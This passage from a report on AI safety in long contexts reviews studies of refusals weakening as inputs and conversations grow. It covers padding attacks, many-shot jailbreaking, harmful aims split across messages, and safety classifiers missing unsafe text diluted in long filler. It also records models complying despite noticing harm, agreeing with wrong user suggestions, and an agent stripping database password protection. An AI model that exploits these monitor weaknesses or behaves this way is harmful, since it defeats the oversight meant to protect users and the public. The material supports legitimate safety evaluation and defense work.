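They attribute much of the switching to a tendency to agree with the user. Their best evidence is "blind switching", in which a model accepts correct and wrong suggestions equally often. On the journal cases, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B accepted 47.2% of each. But choosing at random at every turn would give nearly the same result, so the model may have been confused by the format rather than inclined to agree. GPT-4o accepted correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones, so it was not switching blindly, but it still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. All the models had to answer directly, and they might have switched less often if they had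 reasoned first.

The newest OpenAI model in these experiments is GPT-5.2, so the results don't show how the GPT-6 models behave. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 suggests that training can reduce the problem considerably.

### A study that found no decline with length

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a separate safety layer that reads each new message from the user together with everything before it. If a small classifier in this layer flags a possible risk, a reasoning model checks the case, and the chatbot then receives instructions for responding. The researchers, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, found no significant difference between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18.

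The researchers simulated conversations with patients whose profiles came from real accounts of mental health problems, and five psychologists marked where they saw a risk. The layer's recall, the share of conversations with a risk that it flagged, was as follows:

| Risk | Up to 10 turns | 11 to 18 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 87% | 91% |
| Harm to others | 97% | 91% |

The shorter group had 109 conversations and the longer one had 244. The margin of error for self-harm in the shorter group runs from 72% to 95%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. Only 47 conversations had 19 turns or more, too few for a firm conclusion.

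This result is compatible with the failures in the other experiments because the studies tested different things. Salmani and Lewis tested whether a chatbot kept refusing, whereas Areias and colleagues tested whether a separate system could recognize danger. That system had not taken part in the conversation, so it had no earlier concessions to stay consistent with, and the user was not trying to persuade it. A company could use such a system even if its chatbot is prone to drift.

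The layer also improved the chatbots' replies. The researchers estimate that GPT-5-chat responded properly to a risk 62.9% of the time on its own and 88.5% with the layer. For the open model Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 28.3% to 87.5%.

Timing the alarms was harder. In 55% of the risky conversations, the layer raised its first alarm at the same message as the psychologists, but in 21% it was at least two turns late, and in 8% it never raised one. The psychologists also disagreed with each other about timing, choosing the same turn in 61% of the conversations where more than one of them saw a risk. This supports the idea that some dangers become clear only gradually, and it means a test that scores each message separately will count some reasonable judgments as errors.

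### The privacy cost of a longer memory

Some of these remedies require a company to keep and reuse what people say when they are most vulnerable, and users may reasonably object. OpenAI cited privacy in August 2025 when it explained why it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of misleading users about outside companies that review their conversations. The suit is about human reviewers, not safety summaries, but people who fear that others will read their conversations may say less to a chatbot or stop using it when they need help.

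The objection is weaker within a single conversation. The earlier messages are already on the user's screen and in the chat history, so a safety layer can read them without the company storing anything new. OpenAI's largest reported gain for self-harm, the 50%, was within single conversations.

Using safety summaries across conversations has a privacy drawback. A summary is much shorter than a transcript, but it consists almost entirely of the most sensitive part, and it is kept after the conversation in which the user chose to share that information. OpenAI limits what the summaries cover and how long it keeps them, but its announcement doesn't specify the period or mention a way for users to read or correct them.

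Many notes could also concern people who are in no danger. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are at risk, and that a system flags 92% of them along with 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,380 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about seven in eight notes would be mistaken. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing the problem to medical tests for rare diseases. A mistaken note does little harm if it only makes ChatGPT somewhat more careful, but a mistaken call to the police or a parent could do much more harm. This is a good reason to delete notes soon and not to use them for anything else.

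### What California requires for long sessions

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The definition seems broad enough to include ChatGPT, although the law doesn't name any product.

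As enacted, the law has one rule about long sessions. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must display a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, suggesting a break and stating that the chatbot is not human. For users of any age, operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

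The three-hour rule addresses overuse more than failing safeguards. At two minutes per exchange, a teenager would receive about 90 replies before the first reminder. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the share of safe replies had fallen to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply. The protocol is more relevant to failing safeguards because it has to work at any point in a conversation, but the law doesn't require operators to test it at both the first message and the hundredth.

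## Tests of refusal inside long inputs

The conversation experiments changed the user's messages as well as the length, so they can't show the effect of length alone. Two other experiments kept the harmful request the same and varied the amount of text around it. In one, four models working as agents received up to 200,000 extra tokens. As the input grew, some refused more often and others less often, and two became much worse at completing any task. In the other, 15 models nearly always withheld help when the input stated a harmful aim outright, but gave it more than half the time when they had to infer the same aim in a long input.

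### Harmful tasks with added text

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used AgentHarm, a set of tasks for AI agents that covers eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. Each task takes several steps with simulated tools, such as a search engine, so nothing reaches the real world. A program scores how much of the task the agent completed, and a language model judges whether it refused. The researchers chose the easiest version of the 44 tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would come from the input's length, not the task's difficulty. They ran benign tasks in the same way.

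They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, which is text the agent doesn't need. The table compares inputs without padding to inputs with 200,000 random tokens after the task description, or as many as the model could handle if that was fewer.

| Model | Context window | Change in task success | Refusals of harmful tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | benign from 80% to 40%, harmful down by two-thirds | up from about 5% to about 40% |
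| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | benign down to zero | down from about 80% to 40% or 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | benign down 10 points | slightly down at first, up near the window's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | harmful slightly down from a low start | very high at every length |

Hadeliya and colleagues report that, for the two models with windows of a million tokens or more, success on both benign and harmful tasks fell by over 50% at 100,000 tokens. This describes Grok 4 Fast better than GPT-4.1-nano, whose success on benign tasks did not halve until 200,000 tokens. The paper gives two figures for Grok's final refusal rate, about 10% in the abstract and half the original 80% in the results section.

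The kind of padding also affected GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmful tasks. It did best with fiction, followed by articles on the task's topic and then random tokens, and worst with other tasks that it had to ignore. Chroma's finding that models do better with shuffled text doesn't contradict this, because Chroma shuffled whole sentences, which are much easier to read than random tokens.

Padding after the task description did more damage than padding before it. The researchers suggest that attention works poorly when there is a large gap between an instruction and its execution. Many real agents have this gap because they receive the task first and then collect tool results for hours.

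A rising refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals in very long inputs. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as its performance on harmless tasks declined, and a model that is struggling with a task may write that it can't help. It refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, but its performance was even worse.

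A small share of the refusals came only after the agent had used a tool. This share grew with input length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A late refusal may do no harm if the agent has only run a search, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

The experiment has other limits. GPT-4.1-nano judged its own refusals as well as those of two other models, and three of the four models ran through an intermediary service that may have added its own filters. All four models are at least a year old, so their scores are out of date. The experiment is still useful because it measured both refusal and ability at each length.

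### Aims stated outright and aims left to infer

People may not state a harmful request plainly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests from an established test set and presented each in two ways. One version included the request word for word, while the other required the model to combine information from different places in the input to work out the aim. The inputs contained 0, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of added text from old books.

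The researchers report a "safety ratio", the share of answers that don't fulfill the harmful aim. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. An answer that contained prohibited material but did not fully meet the request therefore counted as safe, so the true refusal rates are probably lower than these:

| Model | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
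| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Average of 15 models | 95% | 56% | 43% | 42% |

Having to infer the aim lowered the average by 44 points even with no added text, while adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 14. Nearly all of that 14-point drop came in the first 16,000 tokens. In a larger run with 520 requests and three open models, however, the average kept falling, from 80.6% to 57.1% to 47.3%.

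As in the AgentHarm experiment, length affected models differently, so one model's result is a poor predictor of another's. Gemini 2.5 Flash became safer in longer inputs, though only from 8% to 22%, and GPT-5.2 recovered some of its loss between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

### Refusing and being able to finish

For a model to help someone do harm, it has to fail twice as a safeguard. It must not refuse, and it must be able to complete the task. In symbols,

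share of harmful tasks completed = (1 − refusal rate) × completion rate

where the completion rate covers only the tasks that the model doesn't refuse. The following numbers are invented to show how the two factors combine:

| Invented case | Refusal rate | Completion rate | Harmful tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model, short input | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| Older model, long input | 40% | 10% | 6% |
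| Newer model, long input | 40% | 90% | 54% |

In the second row, the model refuses half as often as in the first but completes only a third as many harmful tasks, because it has become so bad at doing them. In the third row, a newer model refuses at the same low rate but can handle the length, so it completes nine times as many harmful tasks as the older one. To bring the completion rate back to 6%, its developer would have to raise the refusal rate to 93%.

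GPT-4.1-nano is a real example of the low ability in the second row. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, so the share it didn't refuse fell by about a third, from 95% to 60%. Its score on harmful tasks fell by two-thirds, so its success on the tasks it didn't refuse must have fallen by roughly half, as it did on benign tasks. This estimate is rough because an agent can earn partial credit before it refuses.

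Grok 4 Fast's falling refusal rate looks less dangerous for the same reason. At 200,000 tokens the model completed no benign tasks, so it was unlikely to complete harmful ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 is closer to the third row. It kept most of its ability, and with up to 50,000 tokens of padding it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks.

As models improve, their lack of skill provides less protection against misuse. GPT-6 Astra retrieves the right passage from about a million tokens almost every time, and Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on two models released in September, measures ability separately from refusal. One of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had a version with reduced safety training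 run simulated influence campaigns over several weeks. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for its predecessor. The fully trained versions refused, so protection against this use now depends much more on refusals and other safeguards than on lack of skill. Anthropic cautions that the model has nearly reached the test's maximum score and that the campaigns targeted simulated people.

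The formula covers only people who want to do harm, but a model's poor comprehension is a danger to everyone else. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, attributes 47.7% of 6,015 harmful runs to a misunderstanding of the task. In one run, an agent removed password protection from a database in what appeared to be a live system. A model that understands long inputs better should make fewer such mistakes, even if it also becomes more useful to criminals.

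### Whether better comprehension improves refusals

The two factors may also be connected, because a model that follows a long input more closely should be better at completing a harmful task but may also be better at recognizing what the task is for. The danger falls if this recognition improves faster than the ability to complete the task.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which they varied how much GPT-oss-120b reasoned before answering. These are its safety ratios when it had to infer the aim:

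| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

An answer counts as unsafe here if it fulfilled the harmful aim, so the unsafe share depends on both the model's ability to help and its willingness to do so. At 64,000 tokens, that share fell from 88% to 37%, which means that any improvement in the model's ability to help had less effect than its increased tendency to refuse.

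The researchers also sorted the written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b in tests with 16,000 tokens of added text. The model put the information together but failed to recognize the aim as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The share of cases in which it gave a warning but complied anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Better comprehension would do little to prevent these cases, because the model had already noticed the danger.

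In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful aims with benign ones on similar subjects. With 64,000 tokens of added text, GPT-oss-20b inferred 95% to 100% of the benign aims correctly, but its safety ratio on harmful aims was only 40% to 53%. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well on the benign aims and had safety ratios of 2% to 14% on the harmful ones. Both models could evidently infer aims from long inputs, so most of their unsafe answers reflect a failure to apply the rules about harm to the aims they had inferred.

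Newer models aren't reliably safer. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's safety ratio was 78% and GPT-4.1's was 16%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 6%, well below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that safety training matters more than general ability. Such training can also make a model refuse many more benign requests. One method raised a small open model's average safety ratio on inferred aims from 34.2% to 82.3%, but the model's refusals of benign requests in a separate test rose from 1.6% to 41.2%.

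A better ability to use long inputs therefore raises the risk of misuse unless refusals also improve. They may not improve without training on requests whose harmful aim the user never states.

### What developers have reported

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that long context windows let users include many examples in a prompt, which could weaken a model's refusals. Further training only delayed this effect. Checking and changing prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that training and cleaning up the input each helped somewhat.

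In September 2026, Anthropic reported how often its newest model refused or gave a harmless answer, without the additional safeguards that run alongside it:

| Test | Refused or harmless |
| --- | --- |
| Single harmful requests, no system instructions | 94.67% |
| Single harmful requests, with the chat product's instructions | 99.53% |
| Malicious requests to a coding agent | 90.3% |
| Malicious tasks for an agent that operates a computer | 85.71% |

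The tests contain different requests, so the lower figures for agents don't prove that tools weaken refusals. Anthropic also tested conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered the model toward harm. Its reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and the company says that sustaining such judgments over a long conversation "remains an area for improvement". The report's description of these tests doesn't say how long the conversations were, so readers can't tell how far into them the model's judgment held.

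### What a safety test has to vary

A test for long inputs has to cover several lengths, because refusal rates don't change steadily with length. Grok 4 Fast lost most of its ability between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose and then fell. Someone who tested only a short input and a full context window could miss the range in which a model still works well but refuses less.

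The number of turns is a separate variable from the number of tokens. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, examines when 16 unsafe runs went wrong. The first three failed in the fifth turn, and it took until the eleventh for half to fail. Some agents respected the safety limit at first and crossed it later, so a test that stops at the first refusal would have passed them.

Inputs of the same length can also have different effects. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents a routine debugging job and eight formatting rules, then added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools. In two models, neutral descriptions of at least the same length reduced compliance with the rules much less. Gamage attributes 62% to 100% of the decline in those models to the descriptions' content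 rather than their length.

The type of rule also mattered. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Most safety rules are prohibitions, so a company that checks only whether its agent still produces the required format may not notice that the agent has stopped following prohibitions. The result is limited because Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules, and Gamage did not test whether models stop following a ban on revealing passwords as quickly as a ban on bullet points.

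Tests of agents also need to cover what they do, not just what they write. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta and Saha (2026) gave five models matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to a different outcome once it had tools.

Finally, the test has to distinguish refusal from inability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as a safety refusal only if the model declines because the action is harmful, and reports statements of inability separately. Benign tasks of the same length help, because if a model fails those too, its failure on the harmful tasks is probably not a safety refusal. In *SABER*, 12.5% of runs avoided harm only because the agent abandoned the task or refused unnecessarily.

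Testing every combination is expensive. A test of 100 requests, each in a harmful and a benign version, with three kinds of padding in two positions, needs 1,200 inputs. At 900,000 tokens each, these would cost about $21,600 with GPT-6 Astra, counting only the first step of any agent task. Prompt caching would reduce the cost when the same padding comes before the request, but not when it comes after, which did more damage in the AgentHarm experiment. At 100,000 tokens each, the same inputs would cost about $1,200. A developer could test all the combinations at that length and repeat only the worst ones near the full window, though this would miss any problem that appears only in the longest inputs.

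## Safety classifiers reading long text

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, a safety classifier may still catch it. But developers have mostly trained and tested classifiers on short texts. In an August 2026 study of open classifiers, average recall of unsafe text fell from 76% to 25% as surrounding harmless text increased the input length from 256 words to 32,768 words (about 44,000 tokens).

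### What a classifier does beside the main model

A classifier can read the user's input, the main model's answer or both. It scores the text, and if the score passes the developer's threshold, the software can block the reply or send the case to a person. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation model's scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block, because even a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag.

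Developers run classifiers because they can't rely on refusals alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) states that current training does not make models refuse harmful requests robustly enough. A developer can also adjust or replace a classifier without retraining the main model.

A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares classifiers at thresholds that flag at most 5% of safe items. At that limit, its own model catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, while the best competitors catch about 66% of each. A false alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for a popular chatbot, and raising the threshold to reduce it would also lower the share of harmful text caught.

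### Thirteen open classifiers

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 publicly downloadable classifiers with 4 to 20 billion parameters. It reports 15 sets of results because two of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models were each tested at a strict and a loose setting.

The researchers took safe and unsafe prompts and responses from 17 existing test sets and placed each one among passages from Wikipedia. They had first removed any passage that one of several classifiers flagged, so the filler could not change the correct label. The inputs had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. These are the results for six of the classifiers:

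| Classifier | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False alarm rate, 256 and 32,768 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B (OpenAI) | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% and 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% and 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% and 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.4% and 1.4% |
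| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% and 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 4.3% and 0% |

Across all 15 sets of results, recall fell by 50 points on average, while the share of safe texts that the classifiers labeled correctly changed by only 1.3 points. The paper describes that change as a fall, but its figures for the individual classifiers average to a rise. Stable results on safe text are not necessarily a good sign, since ShieldGemma got every safe text right at the longest length by labeling everything safe.

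WildGuard's false alarms have a different cause. At the longest length, the software could not interpret 39.7% of WildGuard's answers, which counted as errors. A company could detect such answers and send them to a person, whereas a wrong "safe" label gives no warning.

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points, so a steep decline is not inevitable. But larger models also have the problem. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that leading models of early 2026 missed 2 to 30 times as many dangerous actions in agents' records when those actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

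Llama Guard 4 missed almost half of the unsafe texts even at 256 words. Salmani and Lewis used it to label replies in their conversation experiment, so they may have undercounted the unsafe ones.

### Dilution and length

Adding filler also makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of the input, which Chen and colleagues call dilution. To separate dilution from the effect of length itself, they built a second set of inputs filled entirely with copies of the unsafe text. As these inputs grew longer, average recall fell 18 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Dilution therefore seems to account for about two-thirds of the 51-point drop.

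That division is approximate, because a text made of copies of one passage also gives the classifier many chances to notice it. It does show that length can worsen performance even without dilution, as Du and colleagues also found in small models.

In the main test, the classifiers also caught less when unsafe text made up a smaller share of the input. They caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe responses when the unsafe passage made up at least half of the input, but only 31.7% and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. The decline also occurred with filler other than English Wikipedia. Six of the classifiers lost 33 to 41 points on average when the filler was chat, computer code or Chinese text.

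### The cause inside the classifier

After the last token of the input, these classifiers compute one score for "unsafe" and another for "safe", and the higher score decides the verdict. In six of them, Chen and colleagues measured the last token's attention to the unsafe passage. Between the shortest and longest inputs, this attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, while attention to the filler rose. The "unsafe" score's lead over the "safe" score also shrank, until many verdicts changed to "safe". Neither the attention nor the lead fell when copies of the unsafe text replaced the filler.

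The most active 5% of attention heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention to the unsafe passage. Largely the same heads already attended most to the passage in the general models that developers had turned into classifiers, so the safety training appears to have strengthened these heads rather than created them.

To test whether lost attention causes the misses, the researchers hid parts of the input from the six classifiers. On inputs of about 8,000 words or more, the classifiers caught 47.8% of unsafe texts with the full text visible and 70.2% with the filler hidden. When the researchers hid the unsafe passage instead and left an equal amount of filler visible, the classifiers still flagged 24.0% of inputs, so some of the correct flags on full inputs were probably lucky.

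Multiplying the selected heads' attention to the unsafe passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads had no benefit. The selected heads therefore affect recall, but strengthening them recovered less than a third of what the classifiers gained when they read the passage without the filler.

### Repairs without retraining

That intervention requires knowing where the unsafe passage is, which a classifier in use does not. Chen and colleagues therefore developed a version called sharpening, which divides all the attention scores in the selected heads by a number τ between 0 and 1:

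weight(i, j) = e^(score(i, j)/τ) / the sum of e^(score(i, m)/τ) over all positions m up to i

Dividing attention scores by 0.5 doubles the differences between them. In a million-token input, a token whose score leads the others by 10 gets only about 2% of the attention weight. Doubling that lead to 20 raises its share to 99.8%. This sharpening also increases the lead of an irrelevant token, which is a reason to limit it to attention heads that usually pick out the right passage.

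The other repair splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each piece separately and flags the whole input if any piece is unsafe. For both repairs, the researchers chose settings for each input length in advance. They also kept every "unsafe" verdict from the classifier's ordinary reading, so a repair could add flags but not remove them.

The table gives averages for six classifiers. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are truly unsafe.

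| Measure | No repair | Sharpening | Pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score, all lengths | 64.9 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| False alarm rate, all lengths | 16.9% | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one reading | 1 | 1.76 | 2.94 |

On the longest inputs, the classifiers had an F1 score of 79.4 when they checked the text in pieces, compared with 40.2 when they did not. They scored 82.7 on the shortest inputs without checking in pieces, so the method recovered most of the F1 score lost on long text.

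Checking text in pieces improved results by an average of 21.8 points across five tests, and sharpening improved them by 12.6. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because two of the tests contain only harmful texts and so don't measure false alarms. The benefit varied widely, from 40 points for one Nvidia classifier to nothing for PolyGuard, which already performed well. Sharpening also requires access to the classifier's internal calculations, so a company that rents a closed classifier can only check text in pieces.

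### False alarms add up

Some classifiers can only read a long text in pieces. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small model that looks for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The model has a context window of 512 tokens, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the pieces in parallel.

Each piece is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, then for a document of n pieces

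share of harmless documents flagged = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A text of 32,768 words makes 128 pieces of 256 words, and a million-token input makes 2,048 pieces of 512 tokens.

| False alarm rate per piece | Harmless documents flagged, 128 pieces | Harmless documents flagged, 2,048 pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 19% |

A classifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.008% per piece to flag only 1% of harmless documents split into 128 pieces. That is more than 600 times stricter than the 5% limit at which *Iris Content Guard* catches 78.6% of harmful requests.

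In practice the errors are not independent. A crime novel may trigger many false alarms and a gardening manual none, so fewer documents are affected than the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues measured these rates for texts of 32,768 words:

| Words per piece | Number of pieces | False alarm rate | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 512 | 75.5% | 76.1 |
| 128 | 256 | 57.7% | 77.4 |
| 256 | 128 | 45.4% | 78.1 |
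| 512 | 64 | 34.9% | 77.5 |

The classifiers wrongly flagged 14.2% of safe texts that fitted in a single 256-word piece and 45.4% of safe documents made of 128 pieces. Nearly every document would have been flagged if each piece had independently carried a 14.2% risk. However, most of the pieces were Wikipedia text that had already passed several classifiers, while some of the planted texts came from tests designed to look dangerous. If the planted text had a 14.2% false alarm rate, the rate for each of the other pieces was about 0.36%. Ordinary documents have not been filtered this way, so their rate could be higher.

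Larger pieces caused fewer false alarms and barely changed the F1 score, so there was little reason to cut the text very small. Splitting does save some computation. With 128 pieces, attention needs 1/128 as many comparisons as it would for the whole text, although the classifier has to process its instructions again for every piece.

### Harm that no single piece contains

A classifier that reads one piece at a time can't recognize harm that depends on several pieces together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured this with simulated conversations in which a user divides a harmful task into steps that look innocent on their own. The threshold was set so that false alarms affected at most 10% of harmless conversations. A model caught 78% of the harmful conversations when it judged each of the agent's messages in isolation, and 94% when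 it could also read everything that came before.

When given whole conversations, most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tested also wrongly flagged 28% to 48% of those in which the agent refused the first harmful step. The conversations averaged only about 30 messages, so dilution was probably mild, and the advantage of reading the whole conversation could shrink in much longer ones.

When a document is split into 256-word pieces, a 100-word passage has a 39% chance of falling across a boundary. Overlapping the pieces so that a new one starts every 128 words keeps every passage of up to 128 words whole in at least one piece. This nearly doubles the number of pieces, from 128 to 255. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per piece, the share of harmless documents flagged would rise from 12% to as much as 23%. Overlap doesn't help when the related parts are thousands of words apart.

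Summaries can let a model consider distant parts of a long record together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system that Anthropic introduced to monitor agents that operate a computer. A model condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the user's overall activity. This can reveal a click farm, which generates fake clicks on advertisements, even though each click could be part of an ordinary website test.

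Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues do not break these ratings down by length, so the ratings can't show whether summaries of the longest interactions omit more. The summarizer also has to read the entire input, so the method saves work only for the people and models that read the summaries. Anthropic uses the method alongside classifiers to decide which cases a person should review. ChatGPT's safety summaries similarly carry warning signs from one conversation to another.

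### What large developers run on long inputs

Google has published the most about very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using prompts padded with code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of the detectors were probes, tiny networks that take the main model's internal calculations as input. The main model performs these calculations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

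| Detector | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that adds up the highest scores from 20 heads | 0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the prompt | 13.4% | 0.2% |

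The averaging probe dilutes harmful content to an extreme degree, because a 500-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 1/1,800 of the average. Taking the highest scores instead can cause false alarms, as flagging a document for any single piece does, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance.

The selected probe averages the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It checks hundreds of thousands of overlapping stretches this way, yet it raised few false alarms. Neighboring stretches share most of their tokens, so their errors are far from independent. The main model's calculations for each token also reflect the text before it, so the probe's score for ten tokens doesn't depend on those tokens alone. The probe still missed 26% of harmful conversations that escalated over several turns.

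Google's researchers trained the selected probe only on short texts. Training a probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. They also tried passing the cases in which the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error rate than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much. Google has since used this research to deploy probes in Gemini.

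Anthropic's public figures cover shorter texts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the cost of checking from how many tokens each classifier reads and writes, so the cost grows with the input. At first, one classifier read the input and another read only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic then switched to checking each output together with its input, because harm can be spread across separate parts of a text or be visible only when the input and output are read together.

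A classifier that rereads the whole conversation after each new message can use a lot of compute when the conversation is long. With 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, it reads 5.05 million tokens in total, compared with 100,000 if it reads each message once. Prompt caching avoids much of the repeated computation.

Anthropic further reduced the computation needed, to 3.5% of the previous system's, with a probe that reads all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, this system would have refused 0.05% of requests. But the researchers analyzed the probe on texts cut to at most 20,000 tokens, about one-fiftieth of the window Anthropic now offers, and the paper gives no separate results for very long inputs.

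OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores along with answers from its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the moderation model's accuracy for 13 categories of harm but not for different input lengths. Developers who rely on the model for long documents will have to measure how its accuracy changes with length, for example by adding harmless text to cases with known labels. OpenAI doesn't charge for the moderation model, so developers would mainly need time to prepare the cases.

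## Codex and work that outgrows the window

An AI agent that works for hours can produce far more text than its context window holds. When this happens, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shortens the earlier part of the session, a process called compaction. The agent can usually continue its work without trouble, but it often loses instructions about what it must not do.

### How Codex compacts a session

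Codex reads and edits files on a developer's computer and runs commands there. As Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the software adds every command and its result to the input for the next request. The model may call for hundreds of commands before it reports back to the user. When the input exceeds a set limit, compaction works like this:

1. Codex sends the whole input to OpenAI's compaction service. The input must still fit in the context window, so the limit has to be lower than the window.
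2. The service returns a shorter list of items. One is an encrypted item that carries the main state of the work. According to OpenAI's documentation, the list can also include items kept from the old input.
3. Codex uses this list in place of the old input, and the agent continues.
4. When the input reaches the limit again, Codex compacts it again, along with the result of the previous compaction.

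In an early version of Codex, users started compaction themselves, and the model wrote an ordinary summary that became the new input. Most coding agents still rely on some form of summary, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).

The number of compactions depends on how much room each one frees:

number of compactions ≈ new tokens in the session / (limit − tokens left after a compaction)

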